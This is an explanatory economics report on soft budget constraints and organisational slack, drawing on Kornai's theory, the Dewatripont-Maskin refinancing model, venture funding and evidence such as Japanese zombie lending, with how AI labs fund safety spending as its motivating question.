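# Soft budget constraints and investor-funded slack at unprofitable AI labs

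## What are a soft budget constraint and organisational slack?

A soft budget constraint is a firm's expectation that somebody else will cover its losses after the fact. When managers expect this, losses no longer force them to change course or close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term in the 1970s to explain how state-owned firms behaved under socialism, and economists have since applied it to banks, hospitals and private companies. Organisational slack, a separate idea from the study of how firms make decisions, means the resources a firm has beyond the minimum it needs to keep operating, which its managers can direct as they choose. Both ideas are relevant to AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because some labs spend more than their customers pay them, and some of that spending, such as on safety, brings in little money soon.

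### Firms that did not close

Kornai started from the fact, visible to anyone in Hungary, that state firms made losses year after year and stayed open. Gérard Roland, an economist who later wrote with Kornai, outlines the consequences in an appreciation included in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*. A firm that will never shut down keeps asking for more inputs and hardly reacts when their prices change. When most firms in a country behave like this, shortages spread across the economy, and managers, consumers and planners adapt their habits to them.

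The term "budget constraint" comes from the textbook theory of households. A household with an amount of money M, buying quantities q₁ and q₂ of two goods at prices p₁ and p₂, can only plan purchases for which p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ is no more than M. Kornai applied the idea to firms and argued that whether the constraint holds in practice depends on the institutions around the firm. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, points out that both cases existed in socialist economies, where households could spend only what they expected to earn but the state firms that employed them were not limited in this way.

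Those firms received support in several ways. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, lists subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credit, meaning loans that the lender does not seriously expect to recover. Where officials set prices, a firm could also plead for a higher one. Vahabi quotes Kornai's remark that everything was negotiable, only with the authorities and not on the market. Schaffer (1997), in *Do Firms in Transition Economies have Soft Budget Constraints?*, found that after socialism, the main form of support in the fastest-reforming countries had become unpaid tax that governments did not collect.

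The reasons for the state's behaviour are disputed. Kornai attributed it to paternalism. He thought ministries felt responsible for their firms, much as parents do for grown children in debt. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40*, a later reply, argues that the state had stronger reasons than solidarity between officials and the managers below them.

### An expectation, with degrees

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) gives a definition that does not depend on a socialist state and involves two parties. The first is an organisation with a budget constraint, which is supposed to cover its spending out of its own means and to shrink or close if it cannot. The second is a supporting organisation willing to pay some or all of the shortfall, such as a ministry, bank, parent company, supplier or investor. This report calls any such supporter a "backer". The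 constraint is soft only if the first organisation also comes to expect the support and acts differently because of it.

Kornai complained that people kept missing this last condition. *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (Kornai, 2009) says that a rescue is an event, while a soft budget constraint exists in the mind of the decision-maker, who may be right or wrong to count on help. This belief usually comes from past rescues, but a director may also reason that the organisation is indispensable or that influential friends will find the money. One bailout therefore does not create the syndrome. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) repeats the point and also objects to confining the concept to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms.

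Kornai treats the softness of a budget constraint as a probability between 0 and 1, the chance of rescue as the managers themselves judge it. Suppose a manager can take a gamble that gains the firm 4 million half the time and loses it 10 million the other half. The gamble loses 3 million on average, so a firm that must bear its own losses should refuse it. Now let p be the chance that a backer covers the loss. The firm's average result becomes half of 4 million, minus half of 10 million times (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.6. The firm and its backer together still lose 3 million on average, but the backer now bears most of the expected cost of the bad outcome.

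Hungarian hospitals show this pattern over time. Kornai and the health economist Csaba Dózsa's team followed 42 that were in financial trouble in mid-2002, meaning that their overdue debts to suppliers exceeded 3% of a year's spending. The central government or a municipality bailed out 36 of them that year, but 17 of the 36 were still in trouble in December. All 42 stayed open as separate hospitals until 2007, when five closed or merged into others. The state had also rescued 38 hospitals in 1996, and 16 of them were among the 30 it rescued in 2002.

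Kornai infers the expectation of rescue from this record of past rescues. The inference is reasonable, but a hospital can also fall into debt twice because its funding is too low for the patients it must treat, whatever its director believes about bailouts. Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, asked managers directly, surveying 249 firms in Mongolia in 1996, soon after a mass privatisation. Managers imagined that bad market conditions had cut their revenue so far that they might lay off workers, then rated from 0 to 10 how much of the fall the government would make up. About 73% answered 0, so roughly a quarter expected some help. The average answer, converted to a percentage, was 7.5% of the lost revenue where the state owned no shares and 24.4% where the central government owned some.

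The wording probably raises these figures, since it attributes the trouble to the market and puts jobs at stake. Anderson and colleagues chose it because they doubted that managers would admit to expecting money after their own mistakes. They had good reason to ask about beliefs instead of counting subsidies. A firm that receives nothing now may be reckless because it is sure of help later, and governments give subsidies for reasons unrelated to failure.

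### Losses, rounds and runway

Applying these ideas to young private companies requires a few terms from finance. Suppose a firm called Tern sells scheduling software to clinics. It has no cash of its own, so in January it sells new shares to a group of investors for $30 million. A sale like this is called a funding round. The investors end up with a fifth of Tern's shares, so at the price they paid, the whole firm would be worth $150 million, which is its valuation. Tern has received only $30 million, and if the next investors will pay only half as much per share, its valuation falls by half even though it has lost no cash.

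Tern spends $24 million a year on staff, computers and rent, and its customers pay it $9 million, leaving an operating loss of $15 million. Customers cover 37.5% of its costs, a share that may be called its sales coverage. The loss uses up $1.25 million of the investors' money each month, so if nothing changes, the $30 million will last 24 months, which is the firm's cash runway.

We can't tell from Tern's accounts whether its budget constraint is soft. Suppose the founders showed investors a plan to lose $15 million a year for two years and then break even, and the investors judged the risk and bought at a price that reflected it. The loss is then an investment, much like the cost of a factory that has not yet opened. If the founders also believe that Tern will close in month 24 unless the plan works, Tern has a hard budget constraint despite its large loss.

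Suppose the plan fails. In month 24 the software is late, the cash has gone, and the investors put in another $10 million to recover some of what they have already spent. This is a rescue, or refinancing, which means new money for a project that has used up its first funding without paying off. There is a separate theory of why sensible investors would do this. If the founders did not expect the rescue, it cannot have affected how they spent the first $30 million.

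The constraint is soft only if the founders expected the money. Suppose that by month six they had concluded that the investors had put in too much to walk away, and so they hired faster than planned and let the deadline slip. Their budget was soft from that month on, and would have been even if the investors had later refused to provide more money and Tern had failed.

A harder case lies in between, and it is the common one for firms that live on investors' money. The plan itself may count on a second funding round. That alone does not make the budget soft, because the founders may expect the money only if the software works and clinics are buying it, and then failure still threatens them. The budget is soft if they expect the money even if the software fails or clinics don't buy it. Outsiders can rarely observe what the founders expect, and the founders may not be sure themselves.

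Some economists define soft budget constraints more broadly. Vahabi reports a distinction by Szabó between softness after the fact, when a backer pays for a loss, and softness beforehand, when a firm gets cheap loans or tax relief before the year begins. Help in advance eases the pressure on a firm, but a grant of known size runs out, and managers who expect nothing more have good reason to make it last. Limiting the term to cover for losses after the fact separates generous funding from expected rescue, a distinction that matters for companies that raise very large sums.

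### Slack, and who pays for it

Suppose Tern could serve its clinics perfectly well on $22 million a year. The other $2 million, which pays a team to look for rare software faults that no customer has asked it to find, is slack. The idea comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs some payment to stay. In the book's definition, quoted by Suzuki, slack is the difference between the organisation's resources and the payments needed to hold the coalition together. It can take the form of wages higher than needed to keep staff, dividends higher than needed to keep shareholders, or prices lower than needed to keep customers.

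Cyert and March thought slack was useful because a firm with some to spare can absorb a bad year without losing the people it depends on. They also thought it played a part in how firms adapt. But slack can also be waste. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines slack more narrowly, as resources above the minimum a task requires, and attributes it to people inside a firm having different information and different goals. If head office cannot tell what a job costs, a division can ask for more than it needs. Whether Tern's fault-finding team is prudent spending or waste depends on what it finds, and the accounts will look the same either way.

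Somebody has to pay for slack. A firm with market power, meaning that it can keep its prices above cost without losing its customers to rivals, can do so out of the extra profit, which economists call a rent. Its customers then bear the cost. A firm without rents can use outside capital. Tern, for example, pays its fault-finding team out of its investors' $30 million, and without the team its runway would be nearly four months longer. The state can also pay, as it did for Hungarian firms and hospitals. Rents shrink when a good competitor arrives, outside capital stops when investors lose confidence or find a better investment, and state money depends on politics and public finances.

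In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), Kornai argued that a large capitalist corporation also has a softened budget constraint, because it can pass higher costs on in its prices and so all but guarantee its own survival. Vahabi rejects this, arguing that a monopolist tries to make as much profit as possible, while Kornai's state managers aimed only to keep their firms alive. New competitors may also enter a monopolised market, and buyers can refuse a price they think too high. Vahabi adds that Kornai did not pursue the argument in later work. The objection about motives is weaker, since a comfortable monopolist may well stop trying so hard. A simpler reason to distinguish market power from a soft budget constraint is that a corporation living on high prices has no backer. Its customers pay in advance, and if they leave, nobody has promised to make up the difference.

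So whether a firm makes an operating loss is poor evidence of whether its budget constraint is soft. Schaffer met the same difficulty in Hungary, where banks were being strict with firms in 1992 while classifying large volumes of their loans as bad, which could be mistaken for proof of easy credit. An AI lab can likewise lose money for years under investors who planned for the losses and would let it fail, and a profitable lab might take wild risks because its managers are sure that a government or a giant partner would rescue it.

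Some labs can afford to spend on things that will not raise revenue soon, including safety, without endangering their survival. This freedom may come from investors who keep buying shares or from market power over customers, and a lab's losses don't show which. It ends when a funding round fails in the first case, or when a rival offers something as good for less in the second.

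## Why would an investor keep paying for a project it regrets starting?

When Tern's software was late and its cash had run out, its investors put in another $10 million. This may have been weakness or a sound financial decision. Stopping would not have recovered the money they had already spent, so all that mattered in month 24 was whether another $10 million would bring back more than $10 million. It can do so even when no investor would have started the project knowing how it would go.

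Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, built a theory of soft budget constraints on this observation. Most earlier explanations of rescues were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. In their model, the investor keeps paying even though it cares only about profit.

### The model, worked backwards

A founder has no money and needs an investor to fund a project. A good project takes one stage of work to finish, and a slow one takes two. The founder knows from the outset which kind it is. The investor at first knows only what share of founders have good projects, and learns which kind this one is after paying for the first stage.

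Suppose each stage costs 1. A good project returns 1.5 after one stage. A slow project returns nothing after one stage, but returns 1.4 if the investor pays for a second.

The founder asks for money, the investor offers terms, and if they agree, the investor pays the first unit of funding. If the project is still unfinished after that stage, the two can renegotiate. The model depends on this step, in which they can drop the original contract's terms for stopping if both prefer to continue.

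For simplicity, the investor has all the bargaining power and takes the whole return. The founder gets only what an investor can't collect, such as perks, new skills and a reputation for finishing things. In this example, finishing is worth 0.1 to the founder, and closure after one stage is worth −0.1 because of the wasted effort and embarrassment.

Faced with an unfinished project, the investor can pay 1 and get 1.4, a gain of 0.4, or refuse and get nothing, so it pays. In total the project has cost 2 and returned 1.4, a loss of 0.6, but the first 1 does not affect the decision because refusing would not bring it back. The investor is ignoring the money already spent, whereas the sunk-cost fallacy is to continue because of that money. People sometimes wrongly describe the investor's choice as throwing good money after bad.

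The founder of a slow project can do the same subtraction before applying. The founder sees that the investor will make the second payment and that finishing is worth 0.1, and therefore applies. A contract clause threatening closure would change nothing, because both sides will want to drop it when the second payment is due.

The investor must also decide whether to lend at all. If 60% of founders have good projects, it earns 0.5 on each of those and loses 0.6 on each slow one, for an average of 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 per founder. If it could commit to refusing further funding, founders with slow projects would stay away and it would earn 0.30. The investor breaks even when 6 in 11 founders, or about 55%, have good projects. At 50% it would lose 0.05 on average, so it lends to nobody, and the good founders go unfunded because of the slow ones.

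| Investor's average result per founder | 60% good projects | 50% good projects |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the second stage, and everyone applies | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Refuses, and slow founders stay away | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Refuses, but slow founders apply anyway | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Refusing to keep paying is valuable only because it deters founders from starting poor projects, so an investor that turned tough without warning would do worse than one that kept paying. Dewatripont and Maskin state that the threat works only if closure leaves the founder worse off than never having started.

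The threat to refuse more money need not be certain. A slow founder who stands to gain 0.1 if refinanced and lose 0.1 if refused applies only if the chance of refinancing is above one half. This is Kornai's probability of rescue, but the model also gives a reason for the rescue. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) reports a similar proposal for central banks, which would rescue failing banks at random to keep the others guessing. But each refusal still throws away 0.4, and somebody has to go through with it.

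Other remedies also fail. The investor could threaten to punish the founder, but it needs the founder to finish the project. It could pay slow founders to withdraw before it has spent anything, which would cost a little over 0.1 and avoid a loss of 0.6. Dewatripont and Maskin concede this problem in a footnote, and rule out such payments by assuming that there are also hopeless projects, whose founders would apply just to collect the fee. This extra assumption is plausible enough.

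### Profitable slow projects stop too

Suppose some slow projects would return 2.2 after the second stage. Such a project makes 0.2 overall and is worth funding, but after one stage it looks the same as a project that will return 1.4. An investor that refuses to continue funding any unfinished project refuses this one too, so its founder, expecting this, doesn't apply.

In the example, the rule is still worth having. It saves the investor 0.6 on each bad slow project and loses 0.2 on each profitable one, so the investor gains unless more than three quarters of the slow projects are profitable. If the profitable ones return 3, however, the investor loses 1 on each, and the rule loses money overall once they make up more than 37.5% of the slow projects. The case for hard budgets therefore depends a good deal on how much the late successes return.

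Dewatripont and Maskin extend this by letting able founders choose between a quick project and a longer, more profitable one. Suppose 60% of founders are able, the quick project returns 1.5, the long one returns 3, and the other founders still have their projects that return 1.4. If able founders all choose the quick project and investors refuse the rest, the average profit is 0.30. If they all choose the long one and investors pay for everybody's second stage, the average profit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36.

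The patient arrangement is better, but no investor or founder can bring it about alone. If investors believe that unfinished projects are duds, they will stop funding them. Able founders will then choose quick projects, so the unfinished ones really will be duds. The impatient outcome can persist however many founders are able. Dewatripont and Maskin thought their model might explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied on long relationships with banks, seemed less short-termist than American and British ones. They call the model highly stylised and say only that it is consistent with this difference.

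### Making a refusal believable

In this theory soft budget constraints are the norm, and the puzzle is why any investor refuses to keep paying. Dewatripont and Maskin answer that dividing the money among investors makes refusal possible. If the original investor has only 1 unit to lend, a slow project must get its second unit from a new investor, who will value the project less.

Suppose the finished project will sell for either 4 or nothing. The original investor can raise the chance of a sale by working closely with the founder, but each increase costs more than the last, because the cost rises with the square of the chance. The investor does best with a 70% chance, which gives an expected sale value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Subtracting the cost of 1.4 leaves the investor with the 1.4.

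A newcomer who puts in the second 1 cannot see how hard the original investor is working. If it expects a 70% chance of a sale, it will ask for 1.43 of the 4, because 70% of 1.43 is 1. But the original investor then keeps only 2.57 from a sale, so it works less and the chance falls to 45%. Anticipating this, the newcomer asks for 2.22, so the original investor works even less and the chance falls to 31%. After two more rounds, the newcomer needs more than 4, the most the project could sell for. No terms suit both investors, so the project stops, and slow founders do not apply.

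One implication is that an investor who knows a firm well is worse at refusing it more money. Maskin and Xu describe work by Faure-Grimaud and Rochet on banks in former socialist countries, which argued that new managers might be preferable to existing ones for this reason. The existing managers knew the borrowers and could recover more from a rescue, so they would be more willing to arrange one.

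How hard a budget constraint a lender can impose depends mainly on how much money it has free, rather than on its size. A large lender with all its money tied up elsewhere imposes nearly as hard a constraint as a small one, unless one of its other projects pays off in time. Dewatripont and Maskin describe the socialist state, which could print money, as too liquid.

Competition can push a lender that keeps funding slow projects out of the market. Such a lender attracts slow founders and has to recover its losses on them from good projects. If 60% of its projects are good, it must take 1.4 of the 1.5 that each good project returns to break even. A small lender that slow founders avoid can break even by taking 1, so good founders go there instead. This only works if dividing the money among small lenders makes the second payment unprofitable. If even a new lender would gain by making that payment,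 slow founders apply everywhere, and large lenders win because they supervise projects better.

Investors with plenty of money may also fail to agree. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, treat this as something a company might arrange deliberately. Debts that are hard to renegotiate discourage managers from defaulting, but they do damage when the default is not the manager's fault. If Tern had borrowed from a dozen lenders and then lost its customers because clinics' funding was cut, the lenders' disagreements, which had discouraged its founders from defaulting, would help to put a sound firm out of business.

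*The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) cites two studies from the 1990s documenting that frictions in negotiations with creditors are usually substantial and grow with the number of creditors. One reason is that a single creditor can hold out for better terms while the others give way.

A lender might also refuse because it has a better use for the money. Maskin and Xu attribute this argument to Berglöf and Roland, who used it to explain why soft budgets persisted in countries leaving socialism, where good new projects were scarce. In the worked example, a second payment earns 0.4. If slow founders expect refusal and stay away, a new project earns 0.5, so a lender short of funds refuses the rescue. If slow founders expect rescue and apply, a new project earns 0.06 on average, so the lender prefers the rescue. Either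 expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. Rescues also use up money for new projects, so the lender finds fewer good alternatives next time.

The obvious remedy is for the investor to build a reputation for refusing further funding to slow projects. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, admits that the models assume, without explaining why, that this does not work. The omission matters because such a reputation could be worth more than it costs. Suppose an investor has funded 100 founders, 40 of them slow. Refusing further funding to all 40 costs it 16 once. If the next 100 founders have noticed, it earns 30 from them instead of 6, and that gain of 24 more than covers the cost.

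An investor who expects to fund projects for years should therefore be able to refuse more money to one it regrets starting, if later founders see the refusal and conclude that they would be refused too. But founders may blame a closure on that one project and think their own is different. An investor making one enormous bet has no later founders to deter, so it lacks this reason to refuse.

### Research that nobody can judge in advance

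Founders in the Dewatripont–Maskin model know from the start whether their project is good, which is implausible for research. *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment* (Huang and Xu, 1998) instead attributes the ability to stop bad research to disagreement between co-investors. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea in detail.

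In their version, nobody can tell good projects from bad at the start. The founder finds out after the first stage, and the investors only after the second. A founder would most like to finish a bad project in some form, but would rather quit early than have investors close it late. So a founder who expects closure quits on learning the project is bad, while one who expects rescue keeps quiet and spends the second payment. Here a hard budget constraint gets founders to admit that a project is bad, rather than deterring them from applying.

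The two investors close a bad project because they cannot agree on how to save it. The paper's example is a gene therapy for heart disease, funded by a drug company that knows the market and a venture investor that knows the production costs. The therapy does not work out as planned, and rescuing it will cost another 109. The partners can combine it with conventional treatment, or keep the technology and aim at fewer patients. To choose correctly, they would have to pool what each privately knows.

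When demand is strong, the narrower plan is worth 112 to the partners together and the combined treatment only 88. But the drug company's own share is 47 under the narrower plan and 48 under the combined one, so it has a reason to understate demand. Guo and colleagues prove that when interests conflict in this way, no scheme of payments between the partners can both get honest reports and pick the right plan. Choosing by lottery, with the odds the paper assumes, brings in about 105, less than the 109 the rescue costs, so the partners shut the project down. A single owner with both pieces of information would have chosen the narrower plan and continued, spending 109 to get 112.

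The proof depends on the partners' interests conflicting in a rather particular way, and investors who have worked together for years may find it easier to be frank. For evidence, Guo and colleagues looked at medicines with new active molecules that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2018. Drug companies that developed none had 6 research alliances on average, and those that developed at least one had more than 26. This is weak support for the mechanism, since a big company is likely to have more alliances and more new medicines anyway. The comparison also doesn't show who stopped which projects, or when.

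An investor that cannot stop projects later has to choose them more carefully at the start. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, use this to explain why centralised economies kept up in nuclear and aerospace technology but did badly in computers. Officials who could not close failing research relied on expert committees to choose projects beforehand, and ran fewer at once. Committees can choose tolerably well when scientists already understand the principles, as they did in aerospace. They could not do so for the first computers, where trying many approaches and dropping most of them would have worked better.

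### Rescues that nobody regrets

A politician who saves a failing firm may have got what he wanted. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that governments pay because bankruptcy would hurt politicians, for example through lost jobs, unrest, or the loss of a manager's favours.

Maskin sets out a simplified version of a model that Shleifer and Vishny built with Maxim Boycko. Suppose a firm earns 10 with a lean workforce and 6 with surplus workers, and that the extra jobs are worth 5 to a minister. The manager will keep the surplus workers only if compensated for his share of the lost profit, and each 1 of compensation costs the minister 2 to raise and hand over. If the state owns 90% of the profits, it loses 3.6 and the manager loses 0.4, which costs 0.8 to compensate. The total cost is 4.4, less than the jobs are worth to the minister, so the minister pays. If the state owns only 10%, it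 loses 0.4 and the manager loses 3.6, which costs 7.2 to compensate. The total cost is then 7.6, so the minister lets the workers go.

This model has only one stage, and the minister would sign the same deal in advance, so no promise is broken. Dividing the money among several lenders would therefore not help, but selling the firm would, because it makes the favour expensive. The subsidy is not obviously wasteful either. If the minister's value of 5 for the jobs is a fair measure of their worth to the public, keeping the workers is the better outcome.

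Real rescues can mix the two motives. Maskin and Xu point out that a government that cares about jobs as well as profit will refinance more readily than a bank would. If a second payment of 1 will bring back only 0.8, a profit-seeking investor refuses, but a government that values the jobs at 0.3 pays. In a model by Ilya Segal, a monopolist even profits from leaving its costs high, because the government will pay to keep it producing. Private backers can have similar motives. A supplier may rescue a customer to keep its orders, even when the evidence shows that the customer is a bad investment.

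### How well this describes venture capital

Much of the model's set-up fits venture investors, who buy shares in young firms that may well fail. They usually pay in instalments, which is called staged financing, and learn most of what they know about a firm after the first one. As in the model, newcomers know less than existing investors. Maskin and Xu treat the typical venture deal, with several investors in one firm, as an example of financing that makes a refusal to provide more money credible.

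The weakest assumption is that closure hurts the founder. A founder whose firm fails may have earned two years' salary, learned a lot, and made it easier to raise money for the next firm. If failing is better than never having tried, the threat of closure doesn't deter the founder, and the investor is in the last row of the table, where it loses more by refusing to pay than by paying. Some founders stake their savings and reputations on a firm, so how much closure hurts must vary a lot between founders.

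Founders also often keep votes. In the basic model, the investor alone decides whether to continue. Maskin and Xu describe a model by David Li in which the bank and the firm decide together. Li meant it to represent public ownership, but it could also describe a board that the founder controls. Suppose a second payment of 1 would return 0.9 to the investor, who would lose 0.1 and so prefer to stop. The founder gains 0.2 more from finishing the project than from closing it, so the investor would have to pay the founder at least 0.2 to agree to closure. Continuing loses the investor only 0.1, so the investor makes the second payment even though that payment loses money on its own.

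The example's returns don't fit venture capital well either. A good project returns 1.5 and a bad slow one 1.4, while a venture fund typically depends on a few very large successes, some of them late. That is closer to the case where long projects return 3 or more and refusing to fund unfinished ones loses more than it saves. A venture investor who keeps paying may therefore be making a reasonable bet on a late winner, and continued funding alone does not make the founder's budget soft.

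Having several shareholders does not make a firm's budget hard if one of them could fund the next round alone and would gain by doing so. Shareholders cannot demand their money back as lenders can, so a disagreement among them does not bring a firm down while it still has cash. They can only decline to invest more, and half a dozen funds that know each other can quickly agree on whether to do that.

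## What happened to state-supported firms that expected rescue?

Hungary's socialist state covered firms' losses and also moved profit between firms. Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied these transfers in *The bureaucratic redistribution of the firm's profit* (1990), having already approached the subject through firms' own data in *The softness of budgetary constraints* (1987). If one factory earns 20 and another loses 10, the state can take 15 from the first and give it to the second, leaving both with 5. Neither manager then gains or loses anything by running the factory well or badly. Comparing profits before and after the state intervenes is therefore a way to measure how soft firms' budget constraints are without asking managers what they believe.

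When a state props up weak firms, those firms may perform poorly even if the support does no harm, so their poor results do not show that the support made them worse. Nearly every study of soft budgets faces this problem of reverse causation. To isolate the effect of support, a researcher needs differences in support, or better still in expected support, that the firms' own weakness did not cause.

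### Support follows losses

*On the causes of soft budget constraints* examines why some Bulgarian and Romanian manufacturers had soft budgets between 1995 and 1999. It found that a firm's chance of having one was linked to its ownership and the degree of competition in its industry. Concern about jobs also raised the chance, but only for firms that were already making losses. Simply comparing supported with unsupported firms in these countries would therefore partly mean comparing loss-makers with other firms.

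The effect of cutting state support is hard to isolate in the former socialist economies. Governments there cut support to thousands of firms within a few years, but at about the same time they also sold firms, opened markets to competitors and rewrote the banking laws. A factory that improved in 1996 may have done so because its subsidies stopped, because it had a new owner, or because imports had arrived.

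*Investment decisions and the soft budget constraint* follows a large panel of Hungarian manufacturers from 1989 to 1999 and infers how soft their budgets were from the effect of their finances on investment. A firm that must pay its own way can invest only what its cash and credit allow, while a firm with a generous backer is less constrained by them. By this measure, Hungary's financial reforms hardened the budgets of private firms, particularly small ones, but state-owned firms kept their soft budgets. The measure is ambiguous because investment may also follow cash when lenders can't tell that a firm is sound. Since the firms with harder budgets were also the private ones, the comparison cannot easily separate the effect of a stricter budget from that of private ownership.

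That soft budgets persisted in state firms fits the theory that Maskin and Xu survey. They argue that making state firms compete for customers will not harden their budgets if the financial system behind them stays centralised, because a single rich lender will still find it worthwhile to pay for the second stage. The Bulgarian and Romanian results suggest that competition also matters, though it may not be enough on its own.

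### Japanese banks and their worst customers

The evidence on who supported whom is much better for Japan, where data show how much each lender lent to each listed company. Japanese share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Land and shares had been collateral for many loans, and many borrowers were now insolvent.

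*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) explains why Japanese banks kept lending to struggling firms. A bank that classified a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70% of its value, which left it with less capital to meet international requirements. If it restructured the loan instead, for example by cutting the interest, it had to set aside at most 15%. On a bad loan of 100, the bank could therefore set aside at least 55 less by restructuring, even if this did nothing for the borrower's prospects.

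Unlike the investor in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a Japanese bank could not ignore money already spent, because refusing to lend more would have forced it to report the loss on the old loan. The banks also hoped to be rescued themselves if the borrowers did not recover. The government wanted the lending to continue. When it returned the Long-Term Credit Bank to private ownership, it made the buyers promise to keep lending to small and medium-sized firms, and pressured them when they tightened lending standards.

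Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, tested whether credit went to the weakest companies. For companies listed in Tokyo from 1993 to 1999, they recorded whether each lender's loans to each company grew each year. Loans were more likely to grow if the company had low profits relative to its assets or was short of cash and other liquid assets. Banks whose reported capital was within two percentage points of the required minimum were more likely to increase their loans, and there was somewhat weaker evidence that they favoured the weakest companies more strongly than other banks did.

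Struggling companies also ask for more credit than comfortable ones, so this pattern might reflect borrowers' requests rather than banks' motives. Peek and Rosengren tested this by comparing lenders. Most large Japanese companies had a main bank that led their lending and monitored them, and many belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies linked by business and shareholdings. Insurers and other non-bank lenders outside the group had little reason to protect struggling companies. Their response to a company's low profits was about a sixth as strong as that of main banks, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that weak companies were not simply attractive borrowers, though a company in trouble may well go to its main bank first.

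The banks were also not using inside knowledge to pick companies about to recover. Between 1996 and 1998, shares in companies whose total loans had grown did about 2.4% worse over the following year, after allowing for industry and market conditions. The shortfall was above 3% where the main bank had increased its lending. Over 1994–98 as a whole, the shortfall for total loans was under 1% and not statistically significant. These results do not show that the loans did harm, because the money was going to companies in decline, whose shares might have done even worse without it.

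Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) "Unnatural Selection"*, reanalyzed the data behind the version Peek and Rosengren published in 2005. They pointed out that in the type of statistical model used there, the coefficient on a combination of two factors, such as a weak bank and a weak borrower, does not directly give their joint effect. So they estimated the effect of a borrower's weakness separately for banks near the capital minimum and for other banks. Both groups gave more credit to weak firms. This fits poorly with the idea that banks lent to flatter their own accounts, since banks with plenty of capital had less need to.

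The objection would be stronger if the reported capital figures were reliable. Peek and Rosengren say these figures overstated the banks' true position, and that many banks that looked comfortable were not. The banks that Inoue and colleagues count as well capitalised may therefore have had large losses to hide. Loyalty to old customers and pressure from officials may also have been enough to explain the lending without the accounting motive. Either way, the finding that credit went to weak firms stands, and only the reason is in doubt.

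### What the rescues cost healthy competitors

Caballero and colleagues studied how rescued companies, which they call zombies, affected other companies. They identified zombies only by their interest payments, because if they had used low profits or low growth, industries full of zombies would have performed badly by definition.

If the prime rate, the rate that banks charge their best customers, is 2%, a company with 10 billion yen in short-term loans should pay at least 200 million yen in interest a year. If its accounts show only 120 million, a lender is probably excusing some of the interest, and the company counts as a zombie for that year. For bonds, the calculation assumes that the company borrowed at the lowest rate on any convertible bond issued in the last five years, which few could have managed. Because these assumptions set the minimum interest so low, the test is unlikely to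 label a sound company a zombie. But it misses companies that took new loans at normal rates to pay off old ones, and a later check by Hoshi found that it overlooked many firms well known to be in trouble.

Until 1993, between 5% and 15% of listed companies were zombies by this test. By the early 2000s roughly 30% were, and they held about 15% of all assets. The zombies' share of assets rose from 4.5% to 20.4% in construction and from 3.1% to 9.6% in manufacturing. Manufacturers faced competition from abroad, which made them expensive to protect, and foreign companies took over many of the troubled carmakers.

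When a company that ought to have closed keeps its workers and goes on selling, wages stay higher and prices lower than they otherwise would be, so healthy competitors earn less and have less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from about 22,000 yearly observations of listed companies between 1981 and 2002. When these "zombie" companies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, a healthy company's annual investment was lower by about 2.3% of its capital stock.

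This design avoids part of the reverse causation problem, since a healthy company's investment is not why a bank forgave its competitor's interest. Bad times in an industry could still produce many zombies and little investment. To address this, Caballero and colleagues compared healthy companies with zombies in the same industry and year, which removes the effect of anything that hit both equally. Of the 2.3% fall, about 0.9% was beyond the fall among zombies. They treat that part as a lower bound for the damage. The table gives their estimates for the typical healthy company, compared with a Japan in which zombies had kept their 1981–92 share.

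| Industry | Usual investment per year | Investment lost, 1993–2002 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 11.8% | 43.2% | 17.0% |
| Retail | 18.7% | 18.8% | 7.4% |
| Construction | 13.7% | 29.9% | 11.7% |
| Real estate | 9.2% | 28.4% | 11.2% |
| Services | 22.2% | 30.2% | 11.9% |

All the figures are percentages of a company's capital stock. The typical healthy wholesaler lost more than three and a half years' worth of investment, or more than one year's worth by the lower-bound estimate.

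Even the lower bound may be too high. Cheap credit may soften a slump for the companies that receive it, so healthy competitors would cut back more than zombies in bad years even if the zombies did them no harm. Caballero and colleagues partly allow for this by adding each company's sales growth. The effect on investment shrinks a little but remains statistically significant, while the effect on hiring becomes too weak to rely on. They also ran a similar comparison on American companies from 1995 to 2004 and found no such effect, so the method does not produce the result automatically. I trust the direction of the investment finding more than its size.

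Japan's rescued companies seem to have used the money mostly to carry on as before. Job losses rose in every sector Caballero and colleagues examined, as expected after a crash, but they rose less where zombies had multiplied, which suggests that zombies kept workers they did not need. Those sectors also created fewer new jobs, with the sharpest drop in construction. There is little sign that the rescued companies overinvested. In industries with few zombies, healthy companies invested about 2.6% more of their capital stock each year than zombies did, though Caballero and colleagues draw no conclusion from that gap. Kornai's state firms, by contrast, constantly asked for more inputs. Japanese companies got enough to survive, but their banks did not want to fund new factories.

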